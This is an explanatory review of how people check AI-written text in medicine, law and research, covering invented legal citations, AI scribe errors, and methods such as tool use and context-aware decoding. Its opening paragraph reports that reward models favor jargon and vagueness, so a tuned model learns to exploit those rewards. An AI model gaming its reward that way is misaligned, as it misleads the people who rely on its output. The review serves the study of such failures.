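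Reward models can favor qualities that the raters didn't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. It traced the disagreement partly to accidental patterns in the training data. A language model tuned on such rewards could therefore learn to use more jargon than people want.

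Human preferences may also be less firm than this kind of training assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between two unfamiliar texts, then secretly presented the one they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Professionals reviewing a draft are better equipped to check it than crowd workers because they know the field and usually have the record. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send". Four of the replies contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, these were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on Covid vaccination, a failure to recognize signs of a blood clot, and a reply about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis,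 a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the errors in four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts.

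The blood clot and the ketoacidosis are the clearest mismatches with the case, because the warning signs were in the patient's message. The reply about stomach viruses is also generic enough to suit many sick children, and only five doctors flagged the problem. But all the doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the same signs when writing their own replies.

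Doctors can also follow wrong advice that has no persuasive prose, even with the image in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

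The stated source of advice may not matter much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate under either label.

Part of the apparent effect of expert-sounding text may therefore be ordinary deference to a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes clinicians more deferential, but reports that none of the studies it found had tested this directly. A direct test would give doctors the same scan and the same wrong finding, in both polished and clumsy wording.

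In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, misleading answers from a model often failed to improve doctors' diagnoses or made them worse, and showing the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are too imprecise to say how large the effect was. The doctors also tended to rate the misleading answers neutrally or negatively, so they may have doubted them without knowing what diagnosis to give instead.

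### When experts catch the errors

Experts do much better when their job is to find errors. Corbière and colleagues planted errors in radiology reports and asked four radiologists to mark what was wrong. The radiologists marked an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they marked only three errors. With so few false alarms, most of the errors they marked were probably the planted ones, though the averages don't prove it.

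The radiologists also thought that 71% of the invented findings they marked were clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to be significant. In ordinary work, a doctor who leaves an error in a draft may have noticed it and judged it harmless.

In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists judged reports on liver scans using only the images, without knowing which reports were AI-generated. They accepted 75% and 70% of the AI reports, compared with 95% and 100% of the originals. They evidently noticed that the AI reports were worse, but they may still have been generous. The model's F1 score for lesions was 38.4% on scans with one lesion and 21.7% on scans with several, so some of the accepted reports probably described lesions wrongly. Two of the three points on the rating scale counted as acceptance, which would let partly correct reports through.

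Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's may also help. Dong, Lin and Lee (*EduPanel*, 2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score teaching videos, then showed them an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points out of five. The experts' agreement ratings separated altered scores from accurate ones with an AUC of 0.77, compared with about 0.6 for the lay readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study. The experts had watched and scored each video themselves, and they were told to verify the AI's scores. Their task was also easier in one respect, because the study kept only planted errors that people could detect by watching the video.

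Clinicians often know the case before they read the draft, too. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes that an AI drafted from conversations in 200 real appointments. Clinicians mostly edited facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%), and rarely edited style (7.2%). They had heard the conversations, so they could check many details from memory. The study shows that clinicians correct facts, but it does not show how many errors they miss.

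A reader with the patient's record can catch an error that is undetectable from the text alone. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary said that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse, which is a common reason for a higher dose. A clinician with the full record saw that the patient had simply tolerated the starting dose well, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse. The Polish examiners likewise had to look past polished legal prose to find that it referred to nonexistent laws.

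*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out that omissions in any draft are harder to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. It also cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors often produce odd wording, so they are easier to see than a plausible invented reason.

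How hard the output is to check also seems to matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. This fits the contrast between evaluators who had three minutes for a long passage and clinicians who remembered the appointment. But these studies differ in their readers, texts, errors, time and instructions, so comparing them can't show how much each condition contributes.

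### What simulated reviews leave out

In practice, doctors can ignore drafts that they would have to deal with in a simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. A high rate of missed errors in a simulation therefore doesn't mean that the same share of faulty drafts reaches patients.

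Simulations also tend to contain many errors. Four of the 18 drafts in the message study (22%) and 12 of the 40 later suggestions in the mammogram study (30%) were faulty. If errors are rarer in practice, readers may become less watchful and miss a larger share of them. Biro and colleagues suggest that readers in their experiment had already begun to become less watchful, because most of the drafts were sound. But doctors in practice know some of their patients and are responsible for what happens to them, which could make errors easier to catch.

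Real reviewers also have to fit checking into a working day. In one simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. In a study of AI replies to patients, Sarah Preum and colleagues at Dartmouth found that editing a reply may take a doctor longer than writing one. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," Preum says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). If careful checking takes up the time saved, a busy doctor has a reason to stop using the drafts or to check them less carefully.

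## Records of errors in deployed use

The readers in those experiments checked texts that researchers had chosen. Evidence from real courts, clinics and publications comes from incident collections and audits. An incident collection lists errors that somebody noticed and reported. An audit checks every text in a sample and reports the share that contain an error.

A collection of errors can't give an error rate, because it doesn't include the total number of texts. Suppose a collection lists 50 faulty legal briefs. If lawyers filed 1,000 briefs with the help of AI, the error rate is at least 5%, but if they filed 100,000, it could be as low as 0.05%. The collection still gives a minimum number of faulty briefs and shows what the faults look like. Finding a rate requires an audit, which counts all the texts it checks, and that rate holds only for texts like those in the sample.

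### Court decisions about invented material

The best-known collection of incidents is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly citations of earlier cases that don't exist. With some exceptions, it includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material; an opponent's allegation isn't enough. The database doesn't try to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court.

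The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives an early count of 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. According to the legal software company Vaquill, the database had 1,455 entries on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10. It therefore gained about five entries a day between those dates. Most entries involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the nonprofit Free Law Project.

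The count would rise if more people used AI to write filings, if judges and opponents checked citations more often, or if more readers sent cases to Charlotin, so this growth doesn't show that AI tools are getting worse. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Charlotin blames AI that is "just too good — but not perfect". If that is right, better tools could produce more incidents for a while, because people would use them more and check them less.

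Counts also depend on what the compiler includes. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 entries by late October, up from 76 in early September. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported at least 25 affected cases. The two figures are compatible because Lee's count covers the whole UK over several years and includes suspected and disputed incidents, while the Bureau searched published judgments from England and Wales in 2026.

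The Bureau also counted problems other than invented law. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" statement possible. The judges objected to preparing a witness statement this way at all.

Lee provisionally attributes 64% of the UK entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures don't establish comparative rates of error, so they don't show that lawyers are more careful. If self-represented people filed 64,000 AI-assisted documents and lawyers filed 18,000, both groups would have the same rate of one entry per thousand documents.

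### Invented cases and misused cases

In an English case, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a child. Her written record of the decision cited *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal judgment, three times. The CPS disclosed the record in October, and the child's lawyers found that no such judgment existed.

The prosecutor said that she had meant a different case, decided by the House of Lords in 2009. The child's lawyers replied that this case didn't contain the principles in her record either. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but refused to overturn the decision. Several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others. A legal statement can therefore be sound even when the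 case cited for it doesn't exist.

Anyone with access to a legal database could establish that *R v J* didn't exist, but someone had to read and interpret the 2009 case to decide whether it supported the prosecutor's principles.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson divide citation errors more finely in a study of American filings. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes five types:

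- The cited case doesn't exist.
- The name belongs to one case and the volume and page number to another.
- The case is right, but the cited page doesn't contain the relevant passage.
- The quotation doesn't appear in the case.
- The case is real but doesn't support the claim.

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database lookup can find the first two errors, while finding the others requires the text of the opinion. The last error, citing a real opinion for something it doesn't say, is the hardest to catch because the name, court, year and page number are all correct. Courts often state a rule with exceptions, so a reader may have to study much of the opinion to confirm that the brief misstates it.

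Specialist legal tools can make this kind of error too. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis questions such as whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The answers sounded reasonable, but the cases they cited often didn't support them. This is one user's experience and doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows why a link to a real case is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

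Some citations are accurate but out of date. Hicks describes tests in which AI-written briefs relied on decisions that had been set aside, conceded points unnecessarily and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Checking that each case exists and says what the brief claims would catch none of these faults.

*Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made invented citations famous, also involved misused ones. A federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's entry for the case lists ten instances of fabricated case law, seven of misrepresented case law, and one false quotation.

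### Audits of legal tools

*Hallucination-Free?*, an audit by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search a legal database before answering. Given more than 200 questions, the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their responses. The audit counted a response as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support its claim.

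Those tests date from 2024, and the products have changed since. The researchers also wrote some questions to be difficult, including some with false premises, so a lawyer with mostly routine queries might have seen fewer errors.

Liu and colleagues conducted a newer audit, of ChatGPT models rather than legal research products. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default for free users between late 2023 and late 2025. The requests resembled filings in which courts had found invented citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked against two legal databases.

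| Model | Hallucinated citations |
|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | About 25% |
| Best GPT-4o release from mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% |

The rise from 1.23% to 6.57% is unlikely to be due to chance. The newer models also cited more cases per document. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, while GPT-4o cited less famous ones, which are harder to verify. These differences could offset some of the benefit of a lower error rate. None of the models is current, so the trend may not have continued.

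The more citations a document has, the more likely it is to contain a false one, as with claims in a long response. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing a false one at GPT-4o's error rate, and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in documents on obscure subjects, which would lower both figures.

Liu and colleagues' rates aren't comparable with Magesh's because they are per citation instead of per response and include only nonexistent cases and mismatched names. A real case cited for something it doesn't say counts as correct, so the total rate of citation errors must be higher.

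An organization can also respond to an incident by auditing related work. After a CPS lawyer had earlier put invented cases into an extradition appeal, senior managers reviewed 78 cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problems, Legal Futures reports. That is reassuring, but if the 78 cases were a random sample, the true rate of such problems could still plausibly be as high as about 4%.

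### Whether AI made the error

We can count an error as a failure of AI only if we know that AI produced it, and courts often don't try to find out. In the English case *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, the court held that lawyers have the same duty to check AI research as to check a trainee's work or internet search results. A judge can therefore criticize a lawyer for a false citation without establishing where it came from.

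The High Court didn't explain where *R v J* came from. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the Guardian understands that it came from an AI response during an internet search. This is plausible, but the court did not make that finding.

A lawyer cited two cases that didn't exist in her brief for *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on December 4, 2026. She admitted that she hadn't checked the citations properly and couldn't explain how they got there, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It didn't determine where the citations came from, so it is still unclear whether a language model produced them.

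Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found the case in an incident tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence. The entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately but still named generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's rules exclude judgments that don't establish the origin of a false citation. The source was real but didn't support the classification, which is a small example of the same problem as a misused case.

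A lawyer's denial doesn't settle whether AI was used, either. Nine months earlier, the same court had decided *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal. A summary of the case describes 22 problematic authorities in the husband's brief, a mixture of invented cases, false quotations and misstated holdings. His lawyer denied using AI. In its opinion on FindLaw, the court struck the brief and dismissed the appeal. The lawyer later admitted using AI, according to MEXC.

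A citation to a nonexistent case does not prove AI use. Liu and colleagues found a made-up citation in an American filing from 2009, long before language models could have written it. But such citations were rare before language models, so AI is usually the most likely explanation for a new one, especially when a filing contains several.

Software that detects AI writing may not be reliable on legal documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how researchers applied it to complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four state courts. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and many standard phrases, which makes it harder for a detector to tell AI writing from human writing.

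To choose better settings, the researchers used filings from Charlotin's database that they knew to be AI-written. They then estimated how many complaints were more like these filings than like filings from before ChatGPT. By this measure, AI-assisted drafting rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined in 2026.

The method is sensible, and a few wrongly attributed filings in the database shouldn't change the result much. But the filings that courts catch may come from people who barely edited the AI's text. Complaints by more careful users could look different, which would make the estimate too low. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites one study in which paraphrasing AI text reduced a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%, and another in which detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native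 English speakers.

The Stanford estimate describes how people write and doesn't measure whether they get the facts right. Dividing the number of known incidents by the number of AI-assisted complaints wouldn't give an error rate, because nobody checked all those complaints for errors.

### Notes of medical visits

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which draft a note from a recording of the appointment. The note should record what the patient said, what the doctor found and what they agreed to do.

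*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney, Gayre and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of errors from a large American medical group. In one, a doctor mentioned scheduling a prostate examination, and the note recorded the examination as done. In the other, a doctor mentioned problems with a patient's hands, feet and mouth, and the note recorded a diagnosis of hand, foot and mouth disease. Both errors would look normal in a medical note, and both have some basis in the conversation, so a quick search of the transcript for the same words could seem to confirm them.

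Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare AI-written notes with transcripts sentence by sentence to estimate how common such errors are. Their study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, covers 450 notes, produced with 18 combinations of prompts and methods. A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support, and an omission was a relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. An error was major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

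| Error | Sentences affected | Rate | Average per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1.47% | 0.42 |
| Major hallucination | 84 of 12,999 in the notes | 0.65% | 0.19 |
| Omission | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts | 3.45% | 3.8 |
| Major omission | 286 of 49,590 in the transcripts | 0.58% | 0.64 |

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but the notes had an average of 29 sentences. If errors were independent, the share of notes with at least one hallucination would be

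1 − (1 − 0.0147)<sup>29</sup> = 35%

For a note of 60 sentences, the same calculation gives 59%.

At most 42% of the 450 notes contained hallucinations, which would require all 191 hallucinations to be in different notes. The true share could be lower, because one misunderstanding can affect several sentences. If the affected notes had three hallucinations each on average, there would be only about 64 of them, or 14%. A doctor therefore can't work out from a per-sentence rate alone how many notes need correcting.

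The percentages also make omissions look only about twice as common as hallucinations, because omissions are counted as a share of the transcript and hallucinations as a share of the note. There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations per note. Most omissions were minor, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

The study was a development test, so its averages don't describe any particular product in use. Some combinations did much better than others, and by improving the prompts and methods, the researchers reduced major errors below the rates other studies had reported for notes written by doctors.

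A transcript can be wrong, like any case record, and it can also be incomplete. If a doctor examines a patient's abdomen without describing the findings aloud, an auditor checking the transcript can mark "abdomen soft and non-tender" as unsupported, but only the doctor knows whether it is true.

### References in reports and papers

Invented references have also appeared in government reports. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of its welfare compliance system that it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to produce. The Associated Press reported in October that the review cited nonexistent academic works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. A corrected version disclosed the use of a language model, and the department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

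Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors because the review credited a law professor with a book outside her field. Rudge knew her work and had never heard of the book. A reader from another discipline would have had little reason to doubt it.

The share of invented references in scientific writing differs greatly between what models write and what people publish. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of the references written by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those by GPT-4 were entirely invented. The invented references always named real journals but gave the titles of nonexistent articles. Many of the real references had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number.

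Published reference lists seem to contain far fewer errors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined the reference lists of 50 recent survey papers about language models. Its first version reported problems with 17% of the references, but this resulted from how the study had extracted and classified them. When the researchers checked the papers' source files, they found that about 0.14% of the references were fabricated. A few papers accounted for most of the fabrications, which combined parts of real references into works that didn't exist.

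A rate this low is hard to measure. Among 10,000 references, about 14 would be fabricated. If a checking program wrongly flagged 1% of the real ones, the roughly 100 false alarms would make the apparent rate about eight times the true one. Researchers therefore need to confirm each flagged reference by hand before they report a rate.

The 0.14% doesn't show that the models had become that accurate, because most of the references may have come from the authors' own reading, and authors could have removed invented ones before publication. The audit also checked only whether each work existed, so a paper that cites a real article for a result the article doesn't contain would pass.

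### Which errors come to light

An error enters an incident collection only if someone suspects it, has access to the facts and is willing to report it. For a court case, a judge must also mention the error in a decision that the compiler can find. *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an account of the Guardian's story in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reports that Lee's UK tracker may show only a small share of cases because many lower-court rulings are never published.

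Invented court decisions pass through these steps more easily than most errors. Court decisions are public, opposing lawyers want to find mistakes in each other's filings, and nobody can defend citing a case that doesn't exist. If a lawyer misuses a real case, they can argue that it does support the point, and the judge may reject the argument without calling the citation false.

Uneven detection can badly distort the apparent mix of errors. Suppose that 1,000 filings contain an invented case and another 1,000 misuse a real one. If courts identify half of the invented cases but only 5% of the misused ones, a collection of identified errors will list 500 filings with invented cases and 50 with misused ones. Invention would then appear ten times as common as misuse, although the two are equally common.

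Some courts also leave details out on purpose. Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, quotes a tribunal decision that doesn't name the suspected fake cases because a language model might train on the decision and repeat them. This seems a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outside readers from checking whether those cases exist.

Errors about a private case record are much less likely to become public. A doctor who notices a false examination finding in a draft can delete it and usually has no reason to tell anyone. If the doctor misses it, the patient may never read the note, and another doctor who reads it may not recognize the error because they weren't at the appointment. Privacy rules also limit what a hospital can publish about the mistake. The lack of a large public collection of faulty medical notes is therefore not evidence that such notes are rare.

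Sometimes the recording needed to check a note no longer exists. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla, a company whose transcription tool many American clinics used, erased the original audio for what it called data safety reasons. A doctor who later doubted a note could compare it with the transcript, but could not check the transcript against the audio.

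## Trials of methods that tie the text to its case

Developers have tried to prevent errors like these by giving models tools, separating the findings from the wording, changing how models choose words, and cleaning the training data. They have also built checks to catch errors before anyone relies on a text.

A trial of such a method needs to measure coverage as well as the error rate, and to test whether the text still changes when the case does, because a lower error rate alone doesn't show that the method works.

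### Chess comments written with tools

Four of the models in Hebbar and colleagues' audit also wrote comments with access to tools that look up pieces, check legal moves and consult a chess engine. Each cell gives the result without tools, then with them.

| Model | Sub-claim error rate | Factual precision | Recall of expert points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 53.9% → 59.4% | 44.6% → 44.0% |
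| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 55.3% → 56.4% | 45.3% → 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% → 6.7% | 74.2% → 52.0% | 58.2% → 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.6% | 40.5% → 54.8% | 30.1% → 53.2% |

All four made fewer errors. Claude and DeepSeek also covered more of the expert points, while GPT-5.4's coverage didn't improve.

Gemini's precision and recall fell because it reached its limit on tool calls and wrote no comment on 29.8% of positions, which were scored as zero. Where it did comment, its recall was 60.3% and its precision works out at about 74%. Both are close to its results without tools, so the tools did little to improve the comments it wrote.

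With tools, GPT-5.4's precision rose by only 5.5 points, although its sub-claim error rate more than halved. If errors were independent, these figures would imply an average of about 2.5 sub-claims per claim without tools and 5.4 with them. The comments written with tools may therefore have contained more facts per claim. Alternatively, some claims may have failed because they stated a wrong connection between correct facts.

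The remaining errors fit either explanation. With tools, the models rarely put a piece on the wrong square, but they still misjudged whether an idea worked, overlooked defenses and invented forced sequences of moves.

Besides being correct, the facts in an explanation have to be the ones that matter. Suppose a chess game begins with both sides moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, and White then moves a knight to f3. Tools can confirm that the knight came from g1, that a pawn on g2 protects it, and that it controls h4. A comment listing these facts would have perfect precision, but a beginner needs to know that the knight attacks Black's undefended pawn and that moving it helps White to castle. The tools can verify those points too, but they don't rank them above the others.

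The tools had their largest effect on whether the comments called a move good or bad. GPT-5.4's F1 score for identifying bad moves rose from 12.5 to 97.6. This comes close to an edit test, because the benchmark includes 100 positions paired with both the best move and a likely mistake, so a correct verdict has to change when only the move does. But a model can copy the verdict from the engine, so Hebbar and colleagues interpret the gain as better use of engine evidence rather than better chess judgment. The result also doesn't show whether the rest of the comment depends on the position.

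### Deciding the findings before the wording

A radiology model that learns by predicting the next word is penalized for mentioning a true finding earlier than the radiologist did. Seibold and colleagues avoid this by having their system, CheXTR, settle the findings before it writes anything. It works in three steps:

1. **Predict a set of findings.** A neural network reads the X-ray and fills a fixed number of slots, each with one finding or none. A finding has a name, a certainty, a severity and a location among 187 regions of the body. "Small bilateral pleural effusions", for instance, becomes pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), definite, mild, at the base of both lungs.
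2. **Merge duplicates.** Several slots may contain the same finding, especially if the patient has both a front and a side view. A second, small network combines them and decides which findings to keep.
3. **Write the report.** A fixed template turns each finding into a sentence and adds normal statements for common regions without one. Alternatively, a language model with 2 billion parameters writes the report from a numbered list of findings and cites the lines it used for each sentence.

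To train the first network, the researchers had a language model extract the findings from radiologists' reports, so nobody had to mark the images by hand. The network's findings could match the extracted ones in any order.

The table compares both versions with two systems that generate text directly from the image. The control uses the same image encoder and language model as CheXTR, while CheXOne is a larger specialist model trained on about seven times as many X-rays. The findings score is micro-F1 over CheXbert's 14 chest conditions, so both false findings and omissions lower it. RadGraph compares the full reports. Each system received one frontal image per patient.

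| System | Findings, MIMIC-CXR | Findings, OpenI | RadGraph, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph, OpenI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end control | 0.540 | 0.528 | 0.239 | 0.273 |
| CheXTR, language model | 0.606 | 0.549 | 0.265 | 0.289 |
| CheXTR, template | 0.626 | 0.556 | 0.254 | 0.338 |
| CheXOne | 0.592 | 0.549 | 0.300 | 0.344 |

CheXTR with the language model did better than the control on every metric in both collections, and this comparison is the fairest test of the design. Its lead over CheXOne is less clear. Their findings scores are close on MIMIC-CXR and equal on OpenI, and CheXOne scores higher on RadGraph in both collections. Neither version of CheXTR scored higher on GREEN than a fixed normal report on OpenI.

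The RadGraph result partly reflects wording. CheXTR's language model learned from MIMIC-CXR reports and kept their phrasing on OpenI, a dataset from a different source. CheXTR scored below the template even on patients for whom both produced a normal report with identical condition labels.

GREEN also depended on what the template said about healthy regions. In an early version of the system, adding a checklist of common negative findings raised the GREEN score from 0.144 to 0.274, while the findings score barely changed (0.598 and 0.596). A developer who looked only at GREEN might think the system had become much better at reading X-rays.

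Most of the remaining errors seem to arise before the writing step. When the language model received findings taken from the radiologists' reports instead of CheXTR's own, its findings score rose from 0.606 to 0.825. This test isn't possible with an end-to-end system, because it has no list of findings to replace.

There is also good evidence that the findings depend on the image. CheXTR's first network scored 0.488 on the names of individual findings, compared with 0.256 for a baseline without the image. When every name counted equally, the scores were 0.200 and 0.015. But the network found only about 5% of the findings with rare names, where the language prior helps least.

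The locations CheXTR gives for findings are harder to judge. On one collection, the region it gave for a finding always contained the center of the radiologist's box, but placing each finding at its usual location would have succeeded 93.6% of the time. On a second collection, CheXTR succeeded 96.3% of the time and the usual locations would have succeeded 65.0% of the time, which is better evidence that CheXTR used the image. These rates cover only the findings it named, and in the second collection it named 38.7% of those the radiologists had boxed.

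### Heatmaps of abnormal discs

Palau and colleagues tried to improve reports on spine scans by giving models extra visual evidence. They trained a separate network to mark abnormal discs on a heatmap, with one layer for each of the six disc levels. Some models received the heatmap as a second image, but MedGemma received a written summary because it couldn't take two images in this setup.

The table shows how this affected MedGemma-27B. Sensitivity is the share of diseased discs that it reported as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy discs that it did not report as diseased. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, calculated here from the published figures.

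| Disc level | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T12-L1 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 50.0% → 50.0% |
| L1-L2 | 2.1% → 22.6% | 100.0% → 88.8% | 51.1% → 55.7% |
| L2-L3 | 1.8% → 17.0% | 100.0% → 88.3% | 50.9% → 52.7% |
| L3-L4 | 1.5% → 87.5% | 100.0% → 17.5% | 50.8% → 52.5% |
| L4-L5 | 73.9% → 100.0% | 34.4% → 13.4% | 54.2% → 56.7% |
| L5-S1 | 83.7% → 31.3% | 29.2% → 62.9% | 56.5% → 47.1% |

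With the heatmap, MedGemma's sensitivity rose at L3-L4, but it also reported disease in 82.5% of the healthy discs at that level. It went from almost never reporting disease there to nearly always reporting it, and it was hardly better at telling diseased discs from healthy ones. At L5-S1 it moved the other way and ended up slightly worse than chance. The average over the six levels went from 52.2% to 52.4%.

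The study describes specificity at the upper levels as largely maintained. That is fair for L1-L2 and L2-L3, where sensitivity rose by more than specificity fell, but not for L3-L4. Overall, these figures don't support the claim that the heatmaps improved MedGemma's grounding. The extra input clearly changed its answers, but mostly by shifting how often it reported disease at each level.

The fault could lie in the heatmaps, the written summaries or how MedGemma used them. The heatmaps scored well on overlap with the target areas (83.8 out of 100 at L3-L4), but that score counted only pixels where the target showed an abnormality, so it couldn't detect false marks on healthy discs. Giving MedGemma a heatmap from another patient would test how closely its output follows the heatmap. A doctor can still inspect the heatmap alongside the report, which may be useful even if the heatmap doesn't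 improve the report.

### Favoring words that the input supports

Another approach leaves the model and its input alone but changes how it chooses each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice at every step, with and without the input. With *x* for the input, *h* for the text so far and *w* for the next token, the new probability is

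*p*<sub>new</sub>(*w*) ∝ *p*(*w* | *h*, *x*) × [*p*(*w* | *h*, *x*) / *p*(*w* | *h*)]<sup>α</sup>

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In logarithms, the method adds α extra copies of the input term, so α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

In an invented example, a model is about to name the level of a herniated disc and has only two options. The herniation is at L2-L3. The scan raises the model's probability for L2-L3, but not enough to outweigh the prior, which favors the other level.

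| | L4-L5 | L2-L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the scan | 80% | 20% |
| With the scan | 55% | 45% |
| Context-aware, α = 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 27% | 73% |

The original tests of context-aware decoding used models that are now old. For some questions, the researchers had replaced the answer in the accompanying document with a different name, so a model that answered from memory would be wrong. On these questions, the method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. With unaltered documents, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. The altered documents directly tested whether answers depended on the input, and the method increased that dependence, although the model still missed most of the altered answers.

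The larger version of FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on the unaltered questions, gained 4.1 points with altered documents and lost 3.0 with unaltered ones. On news summaries, all eight models tested scored higher on both factual consistency and word overlap with human summaries, so there was no sign that they became more accurate by writing less useful summaries.

The method can also introduce errors, because it amplifies any shift the input causes in the model's predictions, including an accidental one. If the herniation in the example had been at L4-L5 and noise in the scan had caused the same shift, ordinary decoding would have favored the right level and context-aware decoding the wrong one.

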